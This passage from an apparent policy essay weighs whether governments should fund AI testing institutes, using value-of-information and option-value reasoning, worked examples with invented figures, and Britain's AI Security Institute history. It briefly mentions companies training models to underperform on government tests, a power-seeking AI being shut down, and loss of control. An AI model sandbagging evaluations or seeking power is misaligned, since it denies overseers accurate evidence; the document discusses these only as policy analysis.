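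The precedents also suffer from selection bias. Historians write more books about warnings that industry suppressed and that proved correct than about alarms that faded because nothing happened, so a list of famous cases makes the typical warning look more reliable than it is. The cases do show that a profitable industry has a motive to exaggerate doubt, and that governments should be careful about relying on that industry for evidence.

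Even this lesson needs adjusting for AI. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) repeats the comparison with tobacco but concedes that some leaders of AI companies publicize the dangers of their own products. Hiscott mentions the cynical explanation that stressing the risks makes these leaders look like the only people able to manage them. If companies may have reasons both to play risks down and to play them up, the case for testers outside the industry is stronger, because a government cannot correct for a bias without knowing its direction.

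Casper and colleagues also complained that five of the 17 authors behind the 2024 call for evidence had undisclosed ties to companies that AI regulation might affect, including Meta. The complaint was fair. But a conflict of interest is a reason to check an argument closely, and the argument for requiring a higher standard of evidence for more drastic policies holds up when checked.

### Agreement on collecting more

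The two camps agree more about what to do next than their rhetoric suggests. In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues already wanted an early-warning system that would combine laboratory tests of dangerous capabilities with monitoring of real misuse. They also proposed a blueprint pairing possible conditions, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, with suitable responses. Casper and colleagues found the milestones too vague to act on. By July 2025 most of Bommasani's group had become more specific. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make large developers disclose more about their safety practices, and protect independent researchers from legal threats. They also cited tobacco and fossil fuels as cases in which companies had abused appeals to evidence.

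Transformer pointed out that the blueprint resembles the "if-then commitments" that safety advocates had been promoting. Under such a commitment, a developer must have certain protections in place if its model has a certain dangerous capability. A skeptic can agree to this because the protections are required only if the capability appears. Somebody competent has to check whether it has appeared, so even the skeptic has a reason to want a good testing body.

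Narayanan and Kapoor reached a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and they list technical expertise in government among the "no regret" policies that would help even if their forecast is wrong. That November, they joined the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself and superintelligence soon follows, to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. In it, both groups agree that governments need the expertise to track AI and can usefully evaluate models, especially where national security is involved. The two groups disagree sharply about AI, so their agreement here is good evidence that the information rationale appeals to people with very different beliefs about the risk.

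A year later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called advanced AI a transformative technology and announced a new research organization. Part of its job is to test claims that AI will soon automate AI research, so that society gets early warning if they are true. They still expect human institutions to limit the pace of change, and still put more weight on resilience, society's ability to absorb harm, than on restricting models. But two of them, who had rejected probabilities of extinction as a guide to policy, were now building tests for a development that many people fear could lead to extinction.

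Despite this agreement, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, rejects the idea that governments can label some risks "speculative" and give them low priority. The two camps also disagree about which evidence to collect. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety research already focuses too heavily on what models can do, and that researchers know strikingly little about how criminals and hostile states use them. An institute that spends most of its money on capability tests would produce evidence that one camp values much more than the other.

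More evidence may also fail to settle the argument soon. Some members of the two groups met for two days in July 2025 to look for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. They differed wildly about the long run but expected much the same from the next few years. Test results cannot show who is right if both sides predict the same ones. Few participants in the forecasting tournament changed their minds either. The two groups are now trying to design measurements that would distinguish between the futures they predict. An institute that wants to inform this dispute needs such measurements more than it needs another benchmark.

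### What the information rationale can answer

The information rationale is a complete answer to critics who want to see harm before the government pays for tests. Tests are most useful before harm occurs, and a government that waits for a disaster will learn from it what it could have learned from tests with less harm.

The value-of-information argument can only put off the demand for evidence of likelihood. Advocates can say that the institute will help to supply this evidence, which is reasonable for hacking and for help with weapons, but more doubtful for loss of control. Meanwhile, whoever approves the budget must already think, if only roughly, that the danger is likely enough to be worth investigating. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism also applies to this rough judgment, but with less force, because funding the institute limits nobody's freedom and a later government can reverse the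 decision.

The value-of-information argument does not meet the demand for evidence that the program works. A critic can grant that AI may be dangerous and that the state knows too little, and still doubt that this particular institute will find out anything reliable or that ministers will use what it finds. Uncertainty about AI is not evidence that an institute can reduce it. The House leaders asked NIST for good science before the US center had tested any models, and a government can judge from the center's work whether the science is good without waiting to learn how dangerous AI is.

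## How to calculate what the information is worth

The house buyer compared the price of a survey with the chance of a fault multiplied by the saving if the surveyor found it. Statisticians had worked out a general form of this calculation by the 1960s, largely for businesses deciding whether to run a trial before committing money. A government can use the same method to decide whether to pay for tests of frontier AI. It can do this without proof of danger, as long as it starts with a prior, which is an estimate of how likely the danger is before any testing.

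### Perfect and imperfect information

Economists still use the definitions in Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). A decision maker has to choose an action, a, without knowing the true state of the world, θ (theta). Each combination of action and state has a value, u(a, θ), which need not be measured in money. For example, Raiffa and Schlaifer imagine a clinic director who might replace an old drug with a new one, and who uses the number of patients cured to measure both the benefit of switching and the loss from further trials.

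With no more information, the best the decision maker can do is to pick the action with the highest average value, weighting each state by its prior. With perfect information they would learn the true state before choosing. The expected value of perfect information, or EVPI, is the difference between the two:

EVPI = E[max over a of u(a, θ)] − max over a of E[u(a, θ)]

E[…] stands for the average weighted by the prior, and "max over a" means choosing the best action. The term before the minus sign is for a decision maker who learns the state before choosing, and the term after it is for one who chooses first.

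Real tests are imperfect. A test gives a result, z, which makes some states more likely and others less so. The decision maker revises the prior in the light of z and then picks the best action. Raiffa and Schlaifer call the gain from doing this the expected value of sample information, or EVSI:

EVSI = E over z of [max over a of E[u(a, θ) given z]] − max over a of E[u(a, θ)]

A test's net gain is the value of its information minus its cost. No test can be worth more than perfect information, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the most it makes sense to spend. If perfect information about AI were worth £20 million to a government, the government could reject a £60 million laboratory without assessing how good the laboratory's tests were.

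Information is valuable to the extent that it improves a decision, so its value is not proportional to the ignorance it removes. The engineer Ronald Howard illustrated this in 1966 with a company bidding for a contract. The work could cost the company anything from 0 to 1 (in millions of dollars, say), and the lowest rival bid could be anything from 0 to 2. The company's best bid is 1.25, which gives it an expected profit of about 0.28. Finding out its own cost beforehand would add only about 0.01 to that profit, while finding out the rival's bid would add 0.28, because the company could then bid just below it. The rival's bid is 27 times as valuable to know, though its range is only twice as wide. Similarly, an institute with a mission to "minimise surprise" could learn a great deal about AI, but the information would be worth little if ministers would do the same thing whatever it found.

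### Good's theorem

The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information cannot lower the expected value of an ideal decision maker's choice. The idea had already appeared in an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 article by Hosiasson, according to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024).

The proof is short. Suppose a test has two possible results, E1 and E2, with probabilities P(E1) and P(E2). Someone who acts without the test must pick one action and live with its average over both results:

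Value of acting now = max over a of [P(E1) × E(u given a and E1) + P(E2) × E(u given a and E2)]

Someone who waits for the result can pick the best action for each:

Value of learning first = P(E1) × max over a of E(u given a and E1) + P(E2) × max over a of E(u given a and E2)

The person who waits could still pick the same action under both results and do exactly as well as the person who acts now. They will switch only when a result makes another action look better. So learning first is at least as good as acting now, and strictly better if the result might change the choice.

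Good assumed that decision makers maximize expected value and revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. He also needed the information to be free in every respect, and gathering it to have no effect on the events that decide whether an action succeeds. Without such limits, his conclusion is "clearly false", according to *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. A government testing AI can easily violate these conditions. Testers who find a way to make a model design a pathogen have created knowledge that might leak. A company that knows which ability the government will look for may train its model to do badly on that test. These risks have to be weighed against the benefit of testing, but they don't by themselves justify a decision not to test.

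Even where its assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that the value of free testing is at least zero, but a finance ministry needs to know whether the testing is worth more than it costs.

### A worked example

Suppose ministers must decide whether to restrict a new AI model. If the model is dangerous and they don't restrict it, it will do £100 billion of damage. A restriction costs £2 billion, mostly in lost economic benefits, and prevents all of the damage. These figures are made up, and any real estimate would be much less tidy.

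Without a test, the expected cost of leaving the model alone is £100 billion multiplied by the prior. At a prior of 2%, that is £2 billion, the same as the cost of restricting it. Ministers should therefore restrict the model if they think the danger is more likely than 2%, and otherwise leave it alone.

With perfect information, ministers would restrict the model only if it was dangerous. At a prior of 1%, this would cut their expected cost from £1 billion (1% of £100 billion) to £20 million (1% of £2 billion), so perfect information is worth £980 million. At a prior of 0.1%, it would cut the expected cost from £100 million to £2 million, so the information is worth £98 million.

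Now replace perfect information with a test that raises the alarm for 70% of dangerous models and also, wrongly, for 10% of harmless ones. It is easiest to follow the sum by imagining 10,000 models, of which 1%, or 100, are dangerous:

- The test catches 70 of the 100 dangerous models and misses 30.
- It also raises false alarms for 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so there are 1,060 alarms in all.
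- Restricting those 1,060 models costs £2,120 billion, and the 30 missed models do £3,000 billion of damage.
- The total is £5,120 billion, or £512 million per model.

Leaving every model alone would cost £1 billion per model on average, so the test is worth £488 million.

The general formulas use p for the prior, L for the damage, C for the cost of restriction, s for the share of dangerous models that the test catches and f for the share of harmless ones that set it off. If ministers would otherwise leave the model alone:

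Value of the test = p × s × (L − C) − (1 − p) × f × C

This is the damage that true alarms avert, minus the cost of needless restrictions. If ministers would otherwise restrict the model:

Value of the test = (1 − p) × (1 − f) × C − p × (1 − s) × (L − C)

Here the gain comes from not restricting harmless models, and the loss comes from allowing dangerous ones. When either formula gives a negative number, ministers are better off ignoring the test result, so the test is worth nothing to them.

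| Prior | Best choice without a test | Value of perfect information | Value of the imperfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | leave alone | £98 million | nothing |
| 0.5% | leave alone | £490 million | £144 million |
| 1% | leave alone | £980 million | £488 million |
| 2% | either | £1,960 million | £1,176 million |
| 4% | restrict | £1,920 million | £552 million |
| 10% | restrict | £1,800 million | nothing |

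The imperfect test has no value when the prior is below about 0.29% or above about 5.8%, because neither result would change the decision. If a minister starts at 0.1%, an alarm would raise their estimate only to about 0.7%, and they would still leave the model alone. If they start at 10%, an all-clear would lower their estimate only to about 3.6%, and they would still restrict the model.

If the test costs £100 million, slightly more than a year's funding for the UK institute, it pays for itself only at priors between about 0.44% and 5.4%. The lower figure, the break-even probability, is small enough to support the advocates' view that a government can justify testing without thinking a disaster likely. But it is above zero, so in this example they cannot claim that testing is worth paying for whatever the level of risk.

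The test is worth most to people who are undecided. A confident skeptic and a convinced campaigner should both value it little, because neither would act differently on the result. If both support a testing institute, at least one of them probably wants something from it besides help with this decision, perhaps publicity for the danger, better advice on other subjects, or proof that the other side is wrong.

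### Changing the assumptions

The range of priors over which a £100 million test pays for itself shifts a lot when only one assumption changes.

| Change | Lowest prior | Highest prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44% | 5.4% |
| False alarms fall from 10% to 1% | 0.17% | 6.0% |
| Test catches 90% of dangerous models, not 70% | 0.34% | 14.7% |
| Test costs £10 million, not £100 million | 0.31% | 5.7% |
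| Damage is £10 billion, not £100 billion | 5.2% | 40% |

Fewer false alarms mainly help win over skeptics, who worry about restricting harmless models. A higher catch rate does more for people who already favor restriction, because they need to trust a finding of no danger before they will accept looser rules. An institute that wants to be useful to both groups has to improve both rates, and a single accuracy score would hide the difference between them.

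Cutting the cost of the test by 90% matters less than one might expect, because at a 1% prior, needless restrictions cost an average of £198 million per model, about twice as much as the test. The reliability of an institute's alarms may therefore matter more than whether it gets £60 million or £100 million a year.

The formulas can also be used to calculate the loss from misusing a test. Suppose ministers with a prior of 10% treat a clear result as proof of safety and lift the restriction. The test then raises their expected cost by £1.32 billion, from £2 billion to £3.32 billion. If skeptical ministers with a prior of 0.1% feel obliged to restrict every model that sets off an alarm, the test makes them about £131 million worse off. Good's theorem doesn't rule out these losses, because it applies to people who give each result no more weight than it deserves.

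The calculation so far assumes that ministers can do whatever the test result suggests. But Britain cannot yet force a company to share a model, let alone restrict one. If the government managed to act on only one alarm in five, the value of the test at a 1% prior would fall from £488 million to about £98 million, slightly less than the test costs.

### Weak tests

In 1984, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz found that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information is worth nothing at the margin. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* explains that, under those conditions, useful information must bring increasing returns over some range. Governments may therefore be unable to avoid a dispute about the budget by starting with a small, cheap testing program.

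In the worked example, with the prior at 1% and the false-alarm rate at 10%, a test that catches 10% of dangerous models gives no information, because it goes off equally often whether or not there is danger. Improving it until it catches 20% still adds no value, because an alarm leaves the chance of danger below the 2% at which ministers would act. Beyond that point, each extra percentage point of detection adds £9.8 million. At a prior of 0.1%, even a test that caught every dangerous model would be worthless unless its false-alarm rate fell below about 4.9%.

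The theory doesn't go as far as showing that governments should fund a testing body properly or not at all. In the example, ministers who start at exactly 2% benefit from even slightly informative tests, because any evidence can tip their decision. According to *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, the original result also assumes a finite number of possible states and signals, which most studies of how much information to buy do not. Whether returns increase also depends on how the amount of information is measured. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that they never increase under one natural measure but almost always increase over some range under another.

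A budget is none of these measures, since money buys staff and computers, which may not produce good tests. But the theory gives ministers a reason to ask whether a planned program could produce a result strong enough to change their minds, because a program that could not would be poor value however little it cost.

### Priors that nobody can defend

Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody can justify a particular probability of catastrophe, which seems to undermine the whole calculation. Raiffa and Schlaifer knew that people would be reluctant to commit to a number. They wrote that people with very different priors may reach the same decision once they have plenty of evidence. But whether to collect evidence in the first place "must always depend critically on the prior distribution", at least when there is one chance to collect it or each attempt has a substantial fixed cost. They thought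 decision makers had a responsibility to choose the best prior they could, however much they wished they had more to base it on.

An official can't stay neutral by treating every possibility as equally likely. Raiffa and Schlaifer reject that approach because the result depends on how one describes the possibilities. For example, someone who spreads their belief evenly over a machine's failure rate holds a very uneven view of the average number of runs between failures, and neither description is more neutral than the other.

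Raiffa and Schlaifer give an example that shows a problem with testing for rare disasters. Three people consider a process that either succeeds or fails each time. The first thinks every failure rate is equally likely. The second puts most of their belief on rates very close to 0 or 100%. The third gives a 49% chance that the process never fails, a 49% chance that it always does, and spreads the remaining 2% evenly in between. If a long series of trials contains a fair number of both successes and failures, their estimates will be practically the same. But if there are 100 trials and no failures, Raiffa and Schlaifer's formulas give expected failure rates of about 1%, 0.01% and 0.0004%. Similarly, if ministers disagree about how dangerous a model is and it then passes every safety test, they will still largely disagree about the remaining danger.

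The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the choice doesn't always need a precise prior. In the example, the test is worth its cost if the chance of danger is between 0.44% and 5.4%, so ministers need only agree that it falls in that range. They may be able to do so for cyberattacks, where there is some record to draw on. The argument helps less with loss of control, where sincere estimates span a wider range.

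Disagreement inside a government also complicates the calculation. Suppose half the cabinet puts the probability of danger at 0.1% and the other half at 10%. No test result would change any minister's preferred policy, so every minister should consider the test worthless. But if an official averages their estimates, the prior becomes 5.05%, which makes the test worth about £224 million.

The official's sum is correct, but the government will get the £224 million only if it acts on its average view. Otherwise, after a clear result, half the ministers will still want to restrict the model and half will still want to leave it alone. They would have to agree to be bound by the result before anyone knew whose side it would favor. The if-then commitments that Transformer described are agreements of this kind. So a divided government can have good reason to pay for tests that none of its members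 would buy on their own, but it also needs a rule for acting on the results.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

An advocate can always lower the break-even probability by imagining a greater disaster. If the damage in the example were £100 trillion, roughly what the whole world produces in a year, the test would start to be worth something at a prior of about one in 350,000. Few skeptics would insist that the chance is lower than that, so the advocate appears to win the argument without establishing how likely the danger is.

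But raising the stakes also lowers the top of the range. With £100 trillion at risk, the test stops being worth anything at a prior of about one in 17,000, because above that point ministers should restrict the model without testing it. At a prior of 1%, they face an expected loss of £1 trillion. Even if a test that misses 30% of dangerous models found nothing, it would be reckless to leave the model unrestricted to save £2 billion.

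Larger losses therefore move the range without widening it. Before the cost of the test is counted, the prior odds at the top of the range are always 21 times those at the bottom. This ratio, (s ÷ f) × ((1 − f) ÷ (1 − s)) = 7 × 3 = 21, depends only on the test's accuracy, so only a better test can widen the range.

In his 2023 speech, Rishi Sunak called for action on extreme risks however unlikely, but he also preferred testing to early regulation. These positions are in tension, because a loss big enough to make a tiny probability decisive will usually also justify a restriction with few drawbacks before anyone has run a test. To defend testing first, Sunak needed a quite specific belief about the size of the risk, namely that it was serious enough to investigate but not serious enough to call for immediate limits.

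He could reply that no restriction then available would have prevented such a disaster, or that a restriction would have cost far more than £2 billion. Both replies are reasonable, and a British rule could hardly have bound developers in other countries. But if ministers don't know which restrictions work, they need research on safeguards more than they need to know whether a particular model is dangerous.

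Very small probabilities also cause a practical problem, since nobody can tell a chance of one in 20,000 from one in 400,000. In the example, only the first justifies the test. A calculation that depends on that difference is not much use to a government, even if the arithmetic is right.

### Deciding which medical trials to fund

Health economists have applied this method to real research budgets. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued that a health service should adopt whichever treatment looks best on average, even if the result is not statistically significant, and decide separately whether to gather more evidence. Uncertainty matters to that second decision because it determines how much the service might gain by learning that it had chosen wrongly. Raiffa and Schlaifer had already complained that statisticians regarded the numbers .05 and .95 with "superstitious awe".

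The calculation is the same as the one for AI, but multiplied by the number of patients. Suppose a new drug looks better than the old one but has a 20% chance of being worse. If it is worse, each patient who takes it loses health that the service values at £500, so perfect information is worth £100 per patient. If 5,000 patients a year will face the choice for the next ten years, the information is worth £5 million, ignoring any discount for later years, and no trial of the drug should cost more than that. For a rare disease with 50 patients a year, the limit would be £50,000.

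Researchers at the University of York, including Claxton, brought the method to official bodies. REF's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, which records the work's impact for the national assessment of university research, mentions two externally funded pilot studies and further projects funded by the Medical Research Council and the health service's own research program. York researchers were also commissioned to show how the United States could use the method to prioritize trials that compare treatments.

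The same record mentions support from NICE, the body that advises the health service in England on which treatments to pay for. Besides saying yes or no to a treatment, NICE can recommend it "only in research", an option that suits this kind of reasoning. Patients then receive the treatment as part of a study, and their results help decide whether everyone should have it. Approving the treatment outright might make the study harder to run, because patients who can already get a drug have less reason to enter a trial in which they may not receive it.

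Medicine has advantages that AI policy lacks. Researchers can base the prior for a new drug on earlier trials of the same drug, and doctors can count the people harmed. The value of the answer also scales with the number of patients. The nearest equivalent for AI is the number of releases or rules that a finding will inform. A testing method that works on every new model for five years could be worth many times what the single decision in the worked example suggests, while a result about one model may lose its value when the next one appears. Most importantly, NICE can withhold its recommendation until the evidence arrives, whereas governments that rely on voluntary testing cannot stop a release while they wait.

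### Which findings would change minds about AI

The US-based Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure what information about AI risk would be worth to people who disagree about that risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events. They asked each person which future events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions, then asked eight superforecasters and 11 experts to rate a selection of them. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the experts at 16.8%.

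McCaslin and colleagues also use the term "value of information", but they measure it by changes in belief rather than in money. Each participant estimated how likely an event was and how far it would shift their forecast of extinction. A question scores highly if the event is reasonably likely and the shift would be large. The score is a percentage of the maximum possible, so 100% would mean complete certainty about whether extinction will happen and 0% would mean no change in the forecast.

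| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world responds ineffectively (by 2050) | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of their bank accounts, elections, housing or similar (by 2030) | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system that has sought power (by 2050) | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible soon and at low cost (by 2030) | 1.4% | 0.2% |
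| Heavy investment in AI, with aligning it very difficult and politicians inattentive (by 2070) | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No highly capable AI system that also passes tests of alignment (by 2070) | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The scores are low, especially among the superforecasters. On average, even learning whether AI had killed a million people would remove only about 6% of their uncertainty. By comparison, the imperfect test in the worked example would remove about 18% of a minister's uncertainty about whether a model was dangerous, at a prior of 1%. An institute should expect to make more progress on whether one model is dangerous, because that is a much easier question than whether humanity will survive the century.

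The superforecasters also leaned toward evidence of actual harm, as some critics of AI regulation do, while the experts gave more weight to whether developers could make advanced systems behave as intended. A testing institute can investigate that question directly, but evidence of large-scale harm has to come from real events. Its work is therefore likely to change the views of the experts, who are already worried, more than those of the skeptics it might most want to persuade.

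These results are tentative. Between four and eight people answered each question, and the differences between the superforecasters' scores were not statistically significant. The question about shutting people out of ordinary life scored high largely because of one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The groups differed in profession as well as in opinion, so the study cannot separate the effect of expertise from that of worry. Its most solid finding is that, among the questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on public forecasting sites. Careful thought about what to measure produced more informative questions, which should encourage any institute that is choosing its tests.

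A test can change beliefs a lot and still be worth no money. In the worked example, a minister with a prior of 0.1% should pay nothing for the test, even though it would remove about 13% of the minister's uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues did not ask whether an update would change what anyone does, but some of their figures suggest that the experts would act much the same. If no power-seeking incident had occurred by 2050, the experts would have lowered their estimate of the chance of extinction from about 17% to about 10%. Anyone who favors strict limits on AI at 17% would surely still favor them at 10%.

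## Why build the capacity before it is needed

The ministers in the worked example could order a test and see the result before choosing. Britain's technology department could not have done that in early 2023, because it employed almost nobody able to run one. Hiring and equipping people takes time, so advocates of the institutes wanted governments to start before knowing exactly what they would need to test.

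Governments cannot decide when to start building capacity from the value of a single test alone, because the decision also involves option value. Option value is the worth of keeping a future choice open when its alternatives are hard to reverse.

### Waiting in order to learn

Economists developed the theory for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974) began *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* by complaining that studies of pollution treated uncertain damage as certain. Claude Henry published a similar theory the same year. Their measure became known as quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older concept that depends on people's dislike of risk.

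*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives the simplest version. A government can develop a piece of land now, or leave it wild and decide again in a second period. Development is permanent, and by the second period the government will know how much the wild land is worth.

Suppose the land is a valley, and damming it now would bring £10 million in the first period and £50 million in the second. If the government leaves the valley wild, it gets nothing in the first period, and in the second the valley turns out to be worth either £90 million or nothing, with equal chances.

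An ordinary cost-benefit analysis replaces the uncertain value with its average, £45 million. On that basis, building the dam now yields £60 million. Waiting yields only £50 million, because the analyst expects the government to build the dam later anyway. So the analyst recommends building now. This is a mistake, and Fisher admits to having made it too.

The mistake is to ignore what the government will learn. If it waits, it can keep the valley when the valley is worth £90 million and build the dam when it isn't. On average that yields £70 million, which beats £60 million. With D and W for the second-period values of the dam and the wild valley, the formula is:

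Quasi-option value = E[max(D, W)] − max(E[D], E[W])

In the example, this is £70 million minus £50 million, or £20 million. The formula has the same form as the expected value of perfect information, and it can't be negative for the same reason. But the government gets this value only if it doesn't flood the valley in the first period, because once the valley is flooded, it gains nothing by discovering what was there.

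Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in 1994. A firm can build a factory now, at a cost it can never recover, or wait a year to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. The firm should build now only if the expected profit is large enough to make up for losing the chance to wait. Expecting to cover the factory's costs may not be enough.

Fisher tried to prove that Dixit and Pindyck's measure equals quasi-option value. The two are equal when the ordinary analysis favors waiting, but in the valley the ordinary analysis favors building. There, the freedom to postpone raises the value of the whole decision from £60 million to £70 million, so Dixit and Pindyck's measure is £10 million. Quasi-option value is £20 million, but half of it offsets the government's loss from waiting under the ordinary analysis, so quoting all £20 million as the net benefit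 of waiting would double the true figure. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, had already distinguished quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole.

In all these models, postponing a decision is valuable only because the decision maker learns something in the meantime. Fisher assumes that the knowledge arrives with time. For AI, somebody has to run the tests, and a government without its own testers would depend on whatever companies and academics chose to publish. The best option-value argument for an institute is therefore that the government would learn more while it waits.

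### Paying for capacity that may go unused

A government can also treat the institute itself as an option, paying now to be able to respond quickly later. *The Origins of State Capacity* (Besley and Persson, 2009) models courts and tax offices this way, as investments a state makes before it knows how much it will need them.

Besley and Persson's model has two periods. In the first, the government decides how much to spend on institutions. It doesn't yet know how valuable public spending will be in the second period, when there may be a war, but it knows the probabilities. In the second period, it can't collect more tax than its institutions allow. Besley and Persson show that governments invest more in institutions when they expect a greater need for public goods, and less when present needs make public money scarce. If the same holds for AI, a government will find it hardest to pay for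 new capacity in the middle of an emergency.

States have nevertheless built capacity in emergencies. Britain introduced its first income tax in the 1798 budget, under the financial pressure of war with France, and the United States followed in 1861, during the Civil War. These cases show that states can build capacity late, but not how much better Britain and the United States would have done with an income tax already in place.

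In the model, a government that cares equally about all its citizens always invests at least a little in its institutions. This conclusion depends on the first small improvement costing almost nothing. It doesn't apply to AI testing, where a weak test may be worth nothing because none of its possible results would change a decision.

Invented figures can illustrate the argument for starting early. Suppose a government funds an institute for five years at £100 million a year, or £500 million in total. If the government instead waits until it needs the institute, building one takes two years, during which ill-informed decisions cost the country £10 billion a year, or £20 billion in total.

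Building the institute early is worth the money if the chance that it will be needed, multiplied by £20 billion, is more than £500 million, so the break-even chance is 2.5%. This calculation leaves out the cost of building the institute late, but including a few hundred million pounds for that would barely change the answer.

| Change to the example | Break-even chance of need |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
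| The government gets a year's warning | 5% |
| The institute prevents only half of the losses | 5% |
| Building late takes eight months, not two years | 7.5% |
| Ill-informed decisions cost £1 billion a year | 25% |

Even a probability as low as 2.5% is a belief about the world, like the priors in the last section, and ministers need some reason to hold it. Saying that the capacity will be "needed" also assumes something about how expensive ignorance would be. If ill-informed decisions cost only £100 million a year, two years of them would cost £200 million, and building early would lose money even if the need were certain to arise.

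In the UK government's founding paper for the institute, Michelle Donelan called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment". One recent surprise is fair evidence that there will be others, but little evidence of whether an unprepared government would lose £10 billion a year. To support the higher figures, ministers need a specific account of what might go wrong, which decisions they would face and how expert advice would improve those decisions.

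Passing the 2.5% test doesn't mean the full institute is the best purchase either. A small team that cost £20 million a year and cut the delay from two years to one would break even at a 1% chance of need. The full institute would cost £80 million a year more and save one further year of delay, so the extra spending pays only if the chance is above 4%. At 3%, the expected net gain is £100 million for the full institute and £200 million for the small team.

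### How long it took in Britain

Britain's experience gives some idea of how long a government would have to wait if it started late. The Taskforce began work in June 2023 and took less than a year to hire a useful team. After eight months, Hogarth reported 23 technical researchers and a target of 50 to 60 by the end of 2024. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) put the number at more than 30 by May 2024.

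The Frontier AI Taskforce said in October 2023 that its hardest challenge had been recruiting leading researchers, because it couldn't match what companies paid. Civil service rules were another obstacle. The law normally requires fair and open competition for government posts, but these specialists usually expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024 the institute asked for exceptions. The Commission first let it hire a small number of people, with limits on the type of role and the method of selection, and later raised the number. The Commission has since extended this approach to other organizations, so the next body that needs specialists quickly should find it easier to hire them.

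Getting access to models took about as long as hiring. Rishi Sunak announced at London Tech Week in June 2023 that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give British researchers early access, the journalist Ryan Morrison reported. The institute said in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before their release. By November 2024 it had evaluated 16 models, using sets of tests that took thousands of hours to build, according to Ilott and Leung.

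Computing power took much longer. The government announced the Isambard-AI supercomputer in September 2023. It was still under construction in July 2024 and began operating in July 2025, 22 months after the announcement, with about 5,448 AI chips, according to minister Kanishka Narayan's parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the meantime, the Frontier AI Taskforce worked with the prime minister's data science team to get the computing power it needed.

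Even 22 months may be quick for a large computer. The National Audit Office's *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026) found that a new grid connection can take several years. A planned national supercomputer in Edinburgh can start up in 2027 only because the university had already paid for a 30-megawatt connection at the site, in effect buying an option. By contrast, the government canceled a more powerful machine in 2024 because of short-term budget pressure, after reviews had recommended such a system for years.

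The two-year delay in the example is therefore about right for a large computer but too long for a first team of testers. If eight months is enough to begin useful work, the break-even chance of need rises to 7.5%. Britain's speed is good evidence that a determined government can catch up, which weakens the case for starting early. But a government that tried to hire during a crisis might do worse, because other governments and companies would be competing for the same few people.

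Eight months is also a long time when a new model can raise urgent questions within days. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and released its findings six days after the announcement. No government could have hired a team, written the tests and obtained the model in six days.

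### Reasons to wait

The ability to test AI ages quickly, but Besley and Persson assume that capacity doesn't wear out. They note that allowing for wear would not change their main results, which is reasonable for courts and tax offices in a model with only two periods. AI models, however, are improving fast. Their success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*. Once nearly every model passes a test, the test no longer helps distinguish the more dangerous models from the others, and somebody has to write a harder one.

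Equipment also ages, and the National Audit Office says supercomputers often need replacing after about five years. Britain's national supercomputer, ARCHER2, opened 18 months late in 2021 as the 22nd fastest in the world. It would have ranked 13th if it had opened on time, and it has since fallen to 88th.

Money a government spends on testing in the first year therefore buys little of what it will need in the fifth. If ministers knew that any need would arise at the end of the fifth year, they should wait three years before starting to build. That would cut the cost from £500 million to £200 million and the break-even chance to 1%. The reason to pay for the earlier years is that nobody knows when the need will come. Cheap monitoring of public data, of the kind Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021, could be a good investment if it gave even a rough idea of the date. Some of what an institute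 builds, including its software and its staff's experience of working with companies, also lasts longer than its tests.

Dixit and Pindyck's reasoning can also count against the institute. Unspent money is an option, because the government can still spend it on hospitals, defense or a better-designed institute next year. But the firm in their example pays for the whole factory at the start, whereas a government pays an institute's salaries as it goes and can stop after a year if the work looks pointless. In the institute example, it would then have lost £100 million instead of £500 million.

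This reply works only if governments do stop. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, manages a fund for large scientific facilities. The National Audit Office found no evidence that UKRI had slowed or stopped any of these projects to make room for more important ones until December 2025, when UKRI dropped four it had already announced. UKRI had also spent £46 million of a £49 million budget on upgrading a research aircraft by February 2026, when it decided that the aircraft would never fly again.

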